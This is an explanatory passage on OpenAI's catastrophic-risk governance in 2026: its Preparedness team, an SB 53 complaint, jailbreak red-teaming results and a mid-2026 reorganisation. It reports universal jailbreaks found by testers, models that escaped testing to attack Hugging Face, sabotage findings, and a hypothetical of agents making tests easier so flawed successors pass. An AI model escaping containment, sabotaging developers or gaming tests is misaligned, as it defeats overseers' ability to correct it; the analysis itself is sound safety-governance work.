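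The safeguards had obvious gaps. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the second model caught 78% of the risky requests and 89% of the risky answers, but only about a quarter of the answers it flagged were risky. Hired testers then spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, meaning tricks that defeat a safeguard across many requests. They found six that worked completely and 14 that worked in part. In a separate exercise, testers found 132 cases where the monitor failed to block something it should have.

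OpenAI decided that none of this should delay the release. It argued that jailbreaks would be hard to find, that it would still be monitoring the accounts of people who used one, and that it could quickly fix any that became public. The Safety Advisory Group found that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. Yet the UK government's AI Security Institute built a universal jailbreak of its own in only about ten hours. It succeeded on about 78% of a set of forbidden requests when allowed 200 tries at each.

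OpenAI's argument about monitoring may well be right, since an attacker who needs 200 tries is easier to notice than one who needs only one. But because OpenAI had never said how much resistance would be enough, nobody outside the company could check the advisory group's verdict against a standard. Stein-Perlman had made the same complaint ten months earlier.

OpenAI acknowledged other remaining risks. An impostor might pass the identity checks, and a banned user might return under another name. A skilled attacker could also split a campaign into small requests that each look harmless, a risk OpenAI called "under-studied." The safeguards are weakest against someone who, like the hospital gang, already has most of what an attack requires and needs help with only one step.

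### The complaint under California law

Five days after the release, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, was accusing OpenAI of breaking its own framework. If it had, it might also have broken California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which had taken effect that January.

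SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, though some of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million (Mayer Brown, 2025). *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law) requires these large developers to write, implement, comply with and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, reduces the risks and takes account of recognised standards. With each new frontier model, the company must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and describe what part outsiders played in them (Goodwin, 2025).

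The law's threshold for catastrophe, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, is much lower than OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. But the law lets the company choose most of its own rules. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that this set a very low bar, requiring a company to adopt a plan, change it when necessary, and not violate it or lie about it.

For models with High capability in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework lists protection against misalignment as a required safeguard for "large-scale internal deployment". The Midas Project's complaint was that OpenAI had given GPT-5.3-Codex a High rating without putting these protections in place. A misaligned model itself pursues harmful aims, for example by deceiving its developers or sabotaging their research. The worry is that a model good at hacking, used widely inside OpenAI, could disable the systems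 meant to contain it.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It had said the same in the system card, where it acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had completed the full testing and governance process, that the Safety Advisory Group was among those who judged it to lack long-range autonomy, and that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

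The framework's wording mostly supports the critics. OpenAI can cite the phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which appears in the column that describes the risk. But the column that lists the required safeguards, where a reader would look for what OpenAI had promised to do, has no such condition.

OpenAI might have avoided the dispute by following its own procedure. Under the framework, "lack of autonomous capability" is one possible argument that a misaligned model could not do severe harm. OpenAI could have made that argument, with evidence, in a Safeguards Report submitted to the advisory group. Instead it maintained that it was not required to have such safeguards. It also conceded in the system card that its monitoring of internal use worked only after the fact and would not have been adequate for a Safeguards Report.

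The evidence about autonomy was limited. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes. Irregular's results support OpenAI, since a model that cannot finish a multi-stage scenario is unlikely to run a long campaign alone. But American government testers observed progress over tens of hours, and OpenAI itself said the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely acted covertly but was much better at sabotage than earlier models when told to attempt it. Apollo warned that such gains could weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do, and OpenAI's defence was partly such an argument.

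California has announced no finding or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The state sued OpenAI that November over a separate matter, a cyberattack that experimental OpenAI models had carried out in July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

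In the meantime, on 28 May 2026, OpenAI had published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* and named it as its framework under SB 53. The document uses the law's lower threshold for catastrophe and covers four areas of risk. For three of them (cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and loss of control), it sorts models into three tiers. For the fourth, harmful manipulation, it defines no tiers and describes OpenAI's approach as "exploratory". OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. But because OpenAI named the new framework instead, promises found only in the Preparedness Framework, such as the disputed one about misalignment, may no longer bind the company under SB 53, though no court has ruled on this.

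In September there was another complaint, this one about the new document. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 and an earlier preview of GPT-5.6 without publishing the tiers. OpenAI had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework instead, and told Forlini that it was again confident it had complied.

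## The case for one senior head of preparedness

OpenAI went about ten months without a Head of Preparedness and still tested its models before releasing them. Anyone who defends the 2026 appointment therefore has to explain what one senior person adds to several competent teams.

The main argument is that severe risks overlap, and specialists tend to miss the overlaps. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, a cybersecurity specialist could have run every test correctly without noticing that a High rating might trigger a promise about misalignment. Someone responsible for the whole framework is more likely to notice, and to get ambiguous wording fixed before a launch instead of after a complaint.

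A single head can also compare risks across fields. The leads for biology and cybersecurity will each want more testers and computing power, and neither is well placed to judge whether the other needs them more. Similarly, if three specialists each tell the chief executive just before a launch that the risk in their own field is acceptable, nobody has judged the model as a whole. A single head can make that judgment, and can't say afterwards that the problem belonged to another team. OpenAI seems to have wanted this when it advertised for a "directly responsible leader" to build one "coherent" safety pipeline.

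*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (The Next Web, 2026) argued that a named team also gave regulators, reporters and OpenAI's own staff someone to point to after a decision about a Critical model. The article overstates the team's role when it says the team owned that decision, because the Safety Advisory Group rules on thresholds. In its first system card under version 2 of the framework, OpenAI reported that the group had found its o3 and o4-mini models below High in every category. Still, people who want to know why OpenAI chose a particular test are better off asking one person than several teams.

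### The three lines of defence

Banks and airlines had to decide who was responsible for risk long before AI companies did. Many companies use the "three lines of defence" model. Jonas Schuett, then a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, adapted it for AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022).

The first line is the people who make the product, who also manage the risks it creates. In the hospital example, the researchers who train the model would be responsible for training it to refuse the gang's requests. The second line is a separate risk team. Its members know more about ransomware than the researchers do, help them choose safeguards, and challenge them if the safeguards look weak. The third line is internal auditors, who check everyone else's work. They might discover that the risk team had approved a monitor without ever trying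 to get past it. The researchers and the risk team belong to management, while the auditors report to the board of directors.

The scheme's origins are unclear, but it spread after the 2007–2008 financial crisis, which poor risk management had helped to cause. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation used it. In 2022, Schuett found no sign that the big technology companies or the smaller AI laboratories had adopted it, although the big companies did seem to have internal auditors.

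One of Schuett's reasons for recommending it, which applies directly to OpenAI's vacancy, is that a risk can go unmanaged because nobody is responsible for it or because two teams each assume the other is. For example, the researchers who train the model to refuse harmful requests might rely on the monitoring staff to catch persistent criminals, while the monitoring staff rely on the refusals. Schuett also advised against splitting ultimate responsibility for AI risk between executives, because this can dilute it. In his version, a chief risk officer is the "single point of accountability" for the risk-management process and reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

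The evidence for this is thin, as Schuett admits. He found no high-quality study of whether the three lines reduce risk, and noted that they had failed to prevent past scandals and crises. The existing research is about internal audit. One study, which surveyed 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany, found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. That study was small and measured perceptions, and it supports hiring auditors more than hiring a head of risk. Having a single head is a sensible way to organise the work, but nobody has shown that it prevents disasters.

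### Where the head fits

The Head of Preparedness role looks most like Schuett's chief risk officer, though it covers a narrower set of risks. Most of the duties OpenAI advertised belong to a risk team, but they also included safeguards. Schuett assigns many safeguards to the people who build the product, such as training a model on carefully chosen data or restricting who can use it.

OpenAI's advertisements for other jobs on the team mix the two kinds of work even more. The *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* role involved developing new safeguards, building the evaluations that measure the risks, and helping to design exercises in which testers try to break OpenAI's safety systems. The *Data Scientist, Preparedness* role involved finding where filters missed dangerous requests and where they blocked harmless ones, and "quantify[ing] customer impact". Measuring that impact makes sense,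 because a filter that constantly annoys hospital security staff will not stay in use for long. But it means that the people judging whether a safeguard is strict enough must also consider whether it is too strict for customers.

The Preparedness team builds some of the safeguards it assesses. This is a conflict of interest, since people are usually slow to find fault with their own work, and even slower if the fault would delay a launch they have spent months preparing for.

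The arrangement has a good defence, though. Critics of the three lines complain that risk teams often lack the skill to challenge the people who build the product, and may see only what those people choose to show them. A team that builds safeguards has both the skill and the information. Few people in 2026 knew how to stop an AI model from helping with a cyberattack, so it would have been wasteful to forbid the ones OpenAI employed from working on the problem.

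It is better to let the team do both jobs and have someone else check the result. The Safety Advisory Group does some of this checking, but it reads reports that other staff wrote. Outside testers can attack the safeguards directly, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with GPT-5.3-Codex.

Schuett would probably also have worried about giving the second line's duties to a technical safety team like OpenAI's. He noted that such teams rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management, and suggested that companies should generally avoid this arrangement. OpenAI's team was a partial exception. OpenAI's advertisement for a threat modeler listed maintaining the Preparedness Framework and setting targets for safeguards among the team's tasks, so its members very likely saw managing risk as part of their job.

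Directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them, so they need an auditor inside the company who doesn't answer to those executives. No Head of Preparedness could serve as that auditor, however good the person was, because the head was part of management. Schuett argued for a separate function to do this in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023).

Another way to fill it appeared after Scandinaro had left the post. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), reported that his company had begun working with "embedded evaluators", outsiders with much the same access as employees. Schuett had doubted that outside auditors could replace internal ones, because they might lack context, companies might withhold sensitive information from them, and they usually see only a snapshot. Embedded evaluators avoid many of these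 problems because they stay inside the company.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Scandinaro came from Anthropic, which had put more of the equivalent post's powers in writing than OpenAI had. In the first version of its safety policy, Anthropic promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The version in force from July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), makes the officer responsible for carrying out and interpreting the policy, and for overseeing whether the work gets enough resources. The officer also reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy.

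The biggest difference from OpenAI is that the officer's duties include "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions". OpenAI's Head of Preparedness had no written role in such decisions.

Anthropic's officer can also trigger an external review. The company publishes reports on the risks from its models, with some details removed. If a report covers a model that can automate AI research, and the published version omits too much for outside researchers to judge it properly, Anthropic must arrange an external review. Under the policy, the officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can decide that too much is missing, and apparently any one of them can do so alone.

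The policy's governance section does not specify whom the officer reports to, or what happens if the officer refuses approval and the chief executive wants to go ahead. It does provide for staff to report breaches to "at least one executive who does not report to the RSO", which suggests that Anthropic expects the officer to be senior enough to manage executives.

The recent holders have been Anthropic co-founders. Jared Kaplan, who is also the chief science officer, took over from Sam McCandlish in October 2024. Their seniority gives the post more authority than a newly hired head of a small team would have. But it also makes the post less independent. Schuett places the chief scientist at the top of the first line, among the people who build the product, so Kaplan would be approving models that his own side of the company had made.

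OpenAI's arrangement had nearly the opposite weakness, because Scandinaro had no long history with the company's models but also lacked written authority over them. Schuett described a chief risk officer who would be separate from the people building the models and have direct access to the board. Neither company's published rules promise both.

An officer's written powers also depend on the policy they serve. Anthropic once promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In February 2026 it replaced this with a policy that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its officer still approves launches, but against a looser standard. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee giving a personal view pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its commitments.

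### What the team did from February to July 2026

OpenAI's system cards show that the company continued testing and extended its safeguards to many more models while Scandinaro led the team, but not how much of this was his doing.

On 5 March, a month after Altman announced the appointment, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes it as the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI also treated the model as High capability in biology and chemistry, but found that it had no "plausible chance" of reaching High in self-improvement. The cybersecurity safeguards built on those for GPT-5.3-Codex, so much of the work must have begun before Scandinaro arrived.

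The next big release, GPT-5.5, came eleven weeks after the announcement, so it is a better guide to his time in the post. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that testers made targeted attempts to draw out advanced cybersecurity and biology capabilities, and that nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on real uses.

OpenAI also let SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, test two unfinished versions of the model from 2 to 9 April, with the filters for biological content switched off. The model beat every human expert score on SecureBio's tests of expert knowledge. It also did well on tests in which it had to carry out tasks, but those results were less conclusive. SecureBio finished two weeks before the release, which left OpenAI time to add a safeguard or tighten a filter, but hardly enough to rethink its whole approach.

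OpenAI then extended the High safeguards to its faster and cheaper models. GPT-5.5 Instant was the first Instant model it treated as High in both cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI gave the same two ratings to all three GPT-5.6 models, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest, but found none of them High in self-improvement. OpenAI wrote that the models were a "meaningful step up" in cybersecurity but fell short of the framework's highest level.

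Extending the cybersecurity safeguards from one coding model to a whole family of models is hard. A filter for a coding tool mostly handles programmers' requests, while a filter for a general chatbot also has to handle requests from students, novelists and people worried about a strange email.

The Preparedness team's job advertisements describe this kind of testing and filter-building, so the team probably did much of this work. But OpenAI did not date the advertisements, and some may be from before Scandinaro's arrival. They are better evidence of what OpenAI wanted the team to do than of what it did in any particular month.

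The threat modeler would own a "holistic approach" covering misuse, loss of control and self-improvement, and serve as a "central node" between technical and policy staff. The data scientist would extend the team's monitoring to models that sabotage their developers' work. OpenAI was evidently trying to hire people who could provide the broad view that the case for a single head depends on.

Credit for particular work is hard to assign, as the tests of misalignment show. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI also reported how well a second model could spot bad behaviour by reading GPT-5.4's written reasoning. The second model did somewhat worse with GPT-5.4 than with the older GPT-5. On 24 April, OpenAI updated the card to attribute much of the decline on two sets of tests to possible problems with the grading, and promised to leave those tests out of future cards until it had fixed the problems. Good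 evaluators check their work this way, and the advertisements give the Preparedness team a role in tracking misalignment. But the results appear outside the card's chapter on the Preparedness Framework, and another team may well have produced them.

No published test, threat model or safeguard from these months appears to have Scandinaro's name on it. This is only weak evidence that he did little, because managers rarely put their names on their staff's technical work and OpenAI's system cards attribute results to the company. But it does mean that any praise or blame for him personally has to be guesswork.

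### Responsibility without the final say

The most serious problem with the post is that its holder answers for decisions someone else makes. If Altman launched a model against Scandinaro's advice and criminals used it to attack hundreds of hospitals, reporters and lawmakers would ask Scandinaro to explain what went wrong, even though he could not have stopped the launch.

The post might even make other people less careful, since product managers who know that a senior colleague is responsible for catastrophic risk may worry about it less. Schuett quotes critics of the three lines of defence, who have a similar fear that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". A single head solves part of that problem by making one person clearly responsible, but also lets everyone else leave the risk to that person.

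Defenders of the post can reply that a veto matters less than it seems. Blocking a finished model is expensive and humiliating for the company, and a head who did it often would probably lose either the veto or the job. A head whom the chief executive listens to can act months earlier without having to overrule anyone, while engineers still have time to build a better monitor or limit the riskiest abilities to vetted users. The directors' formal power to reverse decisions is also of little use if they don't know which ones need reversing.

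This reply is largely right about how companies work, because a warning that changes a model's design does more good than a veto nobody dares to use. But the argument depends on the head having real access to the chief executive, and there is limited evidence of that. Altman had promised to work with Scandinaro, but the job was within Safety Systems, so there was probably at least one manager between them.

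The head's influence is also hard to see from outside. OpenAI released every model the system cards describe, so the cards are consistent with a head who quietly got safeguards built in time and with one whose advice made no difference. OpenAI did limit one launch at first, offering GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, but it wrote that it did so at the US government's request. Scandinaro may have argued for the same restriction inside the company, or he may have thought it unnecessary.

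Scandinaro could influence a launch only as long as Altman was willing to listen. Written powers would not have removed the need for persuasion, but they would have helped if it failed. For example, if Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer fell out with the chief executive, the officer would still have the duty of approving the next launch until the company replaced the officer or changed the policy.

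## The case for spreading the work across research teams

Scandinaro had led the Preparedness team for about five months when OpenAI reorganised the department it belonged to. By mid-August 2026 he had a different job, and the specialists in each kind of danger reported directly to the company's head of safety. OpenAI's executives argued that the new structure would make its models safer because the people who understand the dangers would work beside those who train the models.

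### The reorganisation of July 2026

On 10 July, Maxwell Zeff of Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, had told staff he was leaving. Heidecke had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst. His exit followed a reorganisation that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had described in a memo to staff. All of OpenAI's safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, who already led alignment research, the work of making models behave as people intend. Glaese became vice president of research and safety, and Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head of Safety Systems under her.

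Chen said OpenAI made the change because it was training models much faster and had shortened its release cycles, which had produced "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". That same week, OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6, which the company said showed worrying forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models. Chen told Wired in a statement that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

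Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader twice in less than two years.

Other safety staff left at about the same time. Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, told colleagues in the week of Heidecke's announcement that he was leaving. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that Sandhini Agarwal had left in July too. She had become chair of the Safety Advisory Group in early 2025, and if she still held that post, the group lost its chair in the same month that the Preparedness team lost its head. Axios also cited a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation of their own. OpenAI therefore attempted integration with a department that had just lost several of its most experienced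 people.

### Whether OpenAI disbanded the team

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. The newspaper said senior staff in existing teams had taken over the team's work by subject, with different people responsible for biological risks and for cybersecurity. Scandinaro was staying at OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then continue that research. Many outlets repeated the story, including The Verge in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team*.

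On 18 August, an OpenAI spokesperson told the technology site The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical capabilities, and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety".

In response to the denial, Engadget apologised in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) for inaccurate information in its original story. It said it understood that the only change to the team was that Scandinaro was no longer Head of Preparedness. TNW put the denial at the top of its article, left the rest unchanged and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first. It also pointed out that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

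In both accounts, OpenAI still does preparedness work and has put a senior person in charge of each subject. OpenAI did not dispute that Scandinaro had moved, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts differ on whether the people doing the work still form one team. In the Financial Times's version they belong to other teams, while in OpenAI's they have kept their team and their leads have the same boss.

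Both versions could be nearly true. If the cybersecurity and biology specialists still plan their tests together and share a budget, "disbanded" is wrong. But if they sit with different research groups and have little in common except Jain, the team exists almost only on the organisation chart. OpenAI's statement fits either case because it covers who the leads report to, but not who works for them or what they decide together.

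OpenAI may also have divided the work by subject before July. Its undated advertisement for a threat modeler mentioned "Bio and Cyber Leads". If OpenAI wrote it before the reorganisation, the company removed the person who coordinated the specialists that summer rather than breaking up a single team. Engadget understood the change in much the same way.

Later evidence also slightly favours OpenAI. In October 2026 its careers site was still advertising for a researcher on the safety of recursive self-improvement. In the advertisement, OpenAI described the Preparedness team in the present tense, as a group that was hiring and that maintained the Preparedness Framework. The description had been the same in June, so perhaps nobody had got round to revising it. A document written after July that credited the team with a piece of work would be much better evidence.

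It is not publicly known whether anyone now holds the title of Head of Preparedness. OpenAI did not name a successor when it denied the report, and Engadget did not name one either. Jain has the closest role, but her job covers all of OpenAI's safety work, including preparedness. OpenAI called her the interim head in July and dropped "interim" in August, so she may now have the job permanently.

For preparedness, the result looks rather like the 2025 arrangement, when several teams shared the work and OpenAI left the post of head empty. This time OpenAI has at least named the executive all the subject leads report to, though it has not named the leads.

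### What safety staff can do inside research teams

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, defended the restructuring to the Financial Times. According to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, he argued that OpenAI's technical advances called for "more robust" safeguards and that the new structure would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

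There is a serious argument behind that statement, even though it sounds like something any company might say about any reorganisation. A separate safety team might receive a nearly finished model two weeks before launch and discover that it can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, the step the hospital gang needs. By then the team can do little more than add a filter, limit access or ask for a delay that nobody wants. A specialist who had worked with the researchers from the start might have seen the skill appear in an early version of the model. The researchers could then have changed the training, or built a monitor before anyone in the company began using the model.

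The example is not far-fetched, since SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 ended just as close to its release.

OpenAI's Pretraining Safety team, part of Safety Systems, works at this earlier stage. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. In a job advertisement, OpenAI gave the team three aims, all of which require work on models before they are finished: developing tests that show when unsafe behaviour first emerges, adjusting early training so that later safety work is more effective, and looking for model designs whose capabilities are easier to control.

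A second reason for moving safety work earlier is that models can now do harm before launch. That July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. A review just before launch could not have prevented that. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. It now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also published initial guidelines for safety cases about training itself in *Research and releases*. Until then, it had mostly written about safety cases for launches.

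OpenAI's new alarm system depends on this kind of cooperation. If the monitoring detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams together. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If safety staff first had to ask for access to the training run, and then for an explanation of it, they would use up most of the half hour.

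Brockman gave a fuller account that September in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. In February OpenAI had launched a programme to control access to its models' hacking skills, because it had foreseen them. The interviewer asked why it had not also used the models to check whether its own test environment was secure. Brockman replied that the environment did have protections, and that some of OpenAI's best engineers had built a much more secure one early in the year. But he accepted that the company had lessons to learn, and said that it now had to have teams "working together very tightly in a loop".

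This exchange makes a better case for integration than Brockman's statement to the Financial Times. Some people at OpenAI knew by February that its models were becoming good at breaking into computers, but a different group ran the computers used to test those models. If a cybersecurity specialist from the first group had worked in the second, someone might have thought to attack the test environment before a model did.

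OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that concrete progress on alignment and monitoring had generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress". One of his examples is the use of human feedback in training, which made early AI assistants possible and made them better behaved. Another is reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, which researchers could not do until they had built models that reason in writing. If this pattern continues, many of the best safeguards will come from people who also make models more capable, and a separate safety team may not be able to recruit them.

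TNW, though critical of the change, acknowledged that a central risk team may file warnings without anyone acting on them. It added that many security organisations had moved their analysts in with the engineers for that reason and considered it an improvement, but it named none.

These arguments are persuasive for having research teams build safeguards, but much less so for having them decide whether those safeguards are good enough. That decision was also part of the Preparedness team's job, and people rarely judge their own work well.

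### Who sees the whole picture

TNW's main criticism was that no single team now held the whole picture. That could be dangerous when a model falls just short of several thresholds. Suppose the cybersecurity lead finds that a new model can carry out most of a large attack but loses track of its plan after a few hours. The self-improvement lead finds that the model is good at writing tools that help AI agents stay on task, though not good enough to count as High. Both leads correctly report that the model is below the threshold in their subject. Someone who read both reports would ask whether the model could write the tool it needs to finish the attack.

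The failure that the Stratechery interviewer identified supports this criticism as much as it supports Brockman. People in different parts of OpenAI each knew half of something important. Putting specialists into more teams is one way to join the halves, and making one senior person responsible for looking across all the teams is another. (Scandinaro was in that position from February to July, and the incident still happened, so having a head was evidently not enough.)

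The other worry is commercial pressure. The three-lines model separates a risk team from the people who build the product so that it can challenge them, and integration gives up at least part of that separation. Glaese is now responsible for both research progress and safety. If a safety lead wants two more weeks of tests and a research lead wants to start the next training run, she can settle the matter herself, and Altman may never learn that they disagreed. With separate leaders, at least one would have a reason to take the dispute to him.

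Pressure was probably rising, too. Chen justified the reorganisation by saying that models were arriving faster. According to TNW, Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on the core ChatGPT business, and OpenAI described the changes to the Preparedness team as streamlining before a public share sale. Jan Leike, the former Superalignment leader, repeated to the Financial Times (FT) his complaint that the company was neglecting safety in favour of appealing products. In a remark quoted by Calcalist, an anonymous source told the FT of "a bubbling sense of anxiety that they're not focused enough on the ball". This is one person's impression, and it may concern the whole company more than preparedness.

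OpenAI could point out that the Safety Advisory Group still reviews every tracked category, so it is responsible for judging the model as a whole. But if none of the reports it receives mentions that two moderate abilities could combine into a dangerous one, its members would have to think of that possibility themselves.

Jain is a better answer because every subject lead reports to her, so at least one person should hear about all the dangers. She is also more senior than Scandinaro was, since his team was inside the department she now runs, and that might make her harder to ignore. But she also has to manage the rest of OpenAI's safety work, including the ordinary harms of a product with about a billion users, and she reports to an executive who also runs research.

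Brockman would probably say that safety staff no longer have to plead with impatient researchers. He told Stratechery that OpenAI treated safety, security, alignment and capability "all as requirements", and that the first three were becoming "almost the bottleneck to development". If researchers cannot start their next big training run until they have shown that it is safe, they will want good safety staff nearby and will want them to succeed. This advantage lasts only as long as researchers cannot get the requirement lowered, so it weakens as they gain more say over the standard.

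OpenAI can also cite its handling of Astra, its next model. On 7 August, about a week after the team's reported end, it found preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it restricted work on the model. Staff could clearly still report unwelcome findings and act on them under the new structure. But this is a single case, and it came just after the Hugging Face attack, when everyone at OpenAI had reason to be careful. The specialists were probably also relying on tests and thresholds from when the team had a head. A better test would be how OpenAI responds in a quiet month if a model comes close to a threshold just before an important launch.

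OpenAI was probably right to move its specialists closer to the training of models, and Brockman's argument for doing so is strong. But the company could have put its biology and cybersecurity experts into research teams and still kept a Head of Preparedness whose only job was to compare their findings. It has not publicly explained why it didn't do both.

### Scandinaro's new subject

TNW described Scandinaro's new work as narrower than his old job and, "on most accounts", harder. His move resembles Mądry's two years earlier, when OpenAI also moved its Head of Preparedness to work on a research topic. Scandinaro's move is not obviously a demotion. Altman had mentioned self-improving systems when he advertised the post, and Scandinaro's first public statement was about "irrecoverable harm", which recursive self-improvement might cause. It is not known whether he asked for the change.

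AI self-improvement was not new to the Preparedness team either. In May, the OECD's *OpenAI Offers High-Paying Role to Address Future AI Self-Improvement Risks* (2026) noted that OpenAI was offering up to $445,000 for a researcher on the team to work on it. So Scandinaro apparently went from leading the team to working on one of its subjects. He may be the "research leader" for self-improvement whom OpenAI mentioned in its denial, but the company has not said so.

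Recursive self-improvement calls for a different kind of threat model from the hospital gang's, because the harm doesn't require a criminal. Suppose a company's AI agents write much of the code for training its next model, and also write the tests that model must pass. The agents have picked up a habit of making tests easier when they can't pass them honestly. The next model passes, inherits the habit, is better at hiding it, and then helps build the model after that. Each generation arrives sooner than the last, so the human researchers have less time to notice what is wrong.

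Kahn (2026) wrote in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that some people expect AI researchers to find new ways of keeping AI under human control, but many safety experts worry that AI's capabilities would improve much faster than those methods. They fear an "intelligence explosion" that leaves people unable to control the results.

OpenAI has not published Scandinaro's duties, but its advertisement for a researcher on the subject suggests what the work involves. The job covers any measure against loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Much of it concerns oversight, such as finding ways to supervise models that are more capable than their supervisors and checking that those methods catch bad behaviour. The researcher might also deliberately train a model to misbehave, to study a problem before it arises on its own.

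Some of the work resembles what the Preparedness team already did. The researcher would track how much of the technical staff's work OpenAI had automated, so that the company could decide how much to invest in alignment and security. The researcher would also strengthen the safety cases for self-improvement and look for dangers that everyone else had missed. A less familiar task is to prototype technical methods for checking whether AI developers are keeping to a future safety agreement. Governments or companies may be more willing to sign one if they can tell when somebody is cheating.

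OpenAI acknowledged in the advertisement that the work depends on anticipating risks that "might not exist now", so it wanted people with good strategic judgement. This differs greatly from Mądry's ambition in 2023 to replace hypothetical scenarios with measurements. It is hard to measure how a model will behave before it is built, and once it exists, much of the time to prepare may be gone.

The subject was pressing because OpenAI had already automated much of its research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reported that by mid-August, AI agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had run for less total time than people had worked. The typical researcher had made only modest use of coding agents at the start of the year, but now used more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI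 charges its customers. The heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000 worth a day.

Kahn wrote that the agents produced more than three days of "research output" for each human day, but OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, so one that spends eight hours on a useless experiment counts as a full workday. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power. OpenAI warned that the overall pace of research probably would not keep up with these figures.

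People still did the parts of the job that are hardest to hand over to agents. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once. Only a tiny share of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. According to OpenAI, its staff still set the research priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

Even so, OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September, meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That may not be far below the High threshold for self-improvement, which is defined by comparison to a very good mid-career engineer. Someone has to decide when a system has crossed that threshold, and OpenAI aims to build a fully fledged automated researcher by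 March 2028.

In the same post, OpenAI admitted that it had not yet found a safe way to reach full recursive self-improvement while keeping models aligned. Pachocki wrote on the same day that he expected progress could continue at its current speed until AI systems were improving themselves, and that he was "concerned no one is prepared for the consequences". He called for extreme caution and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

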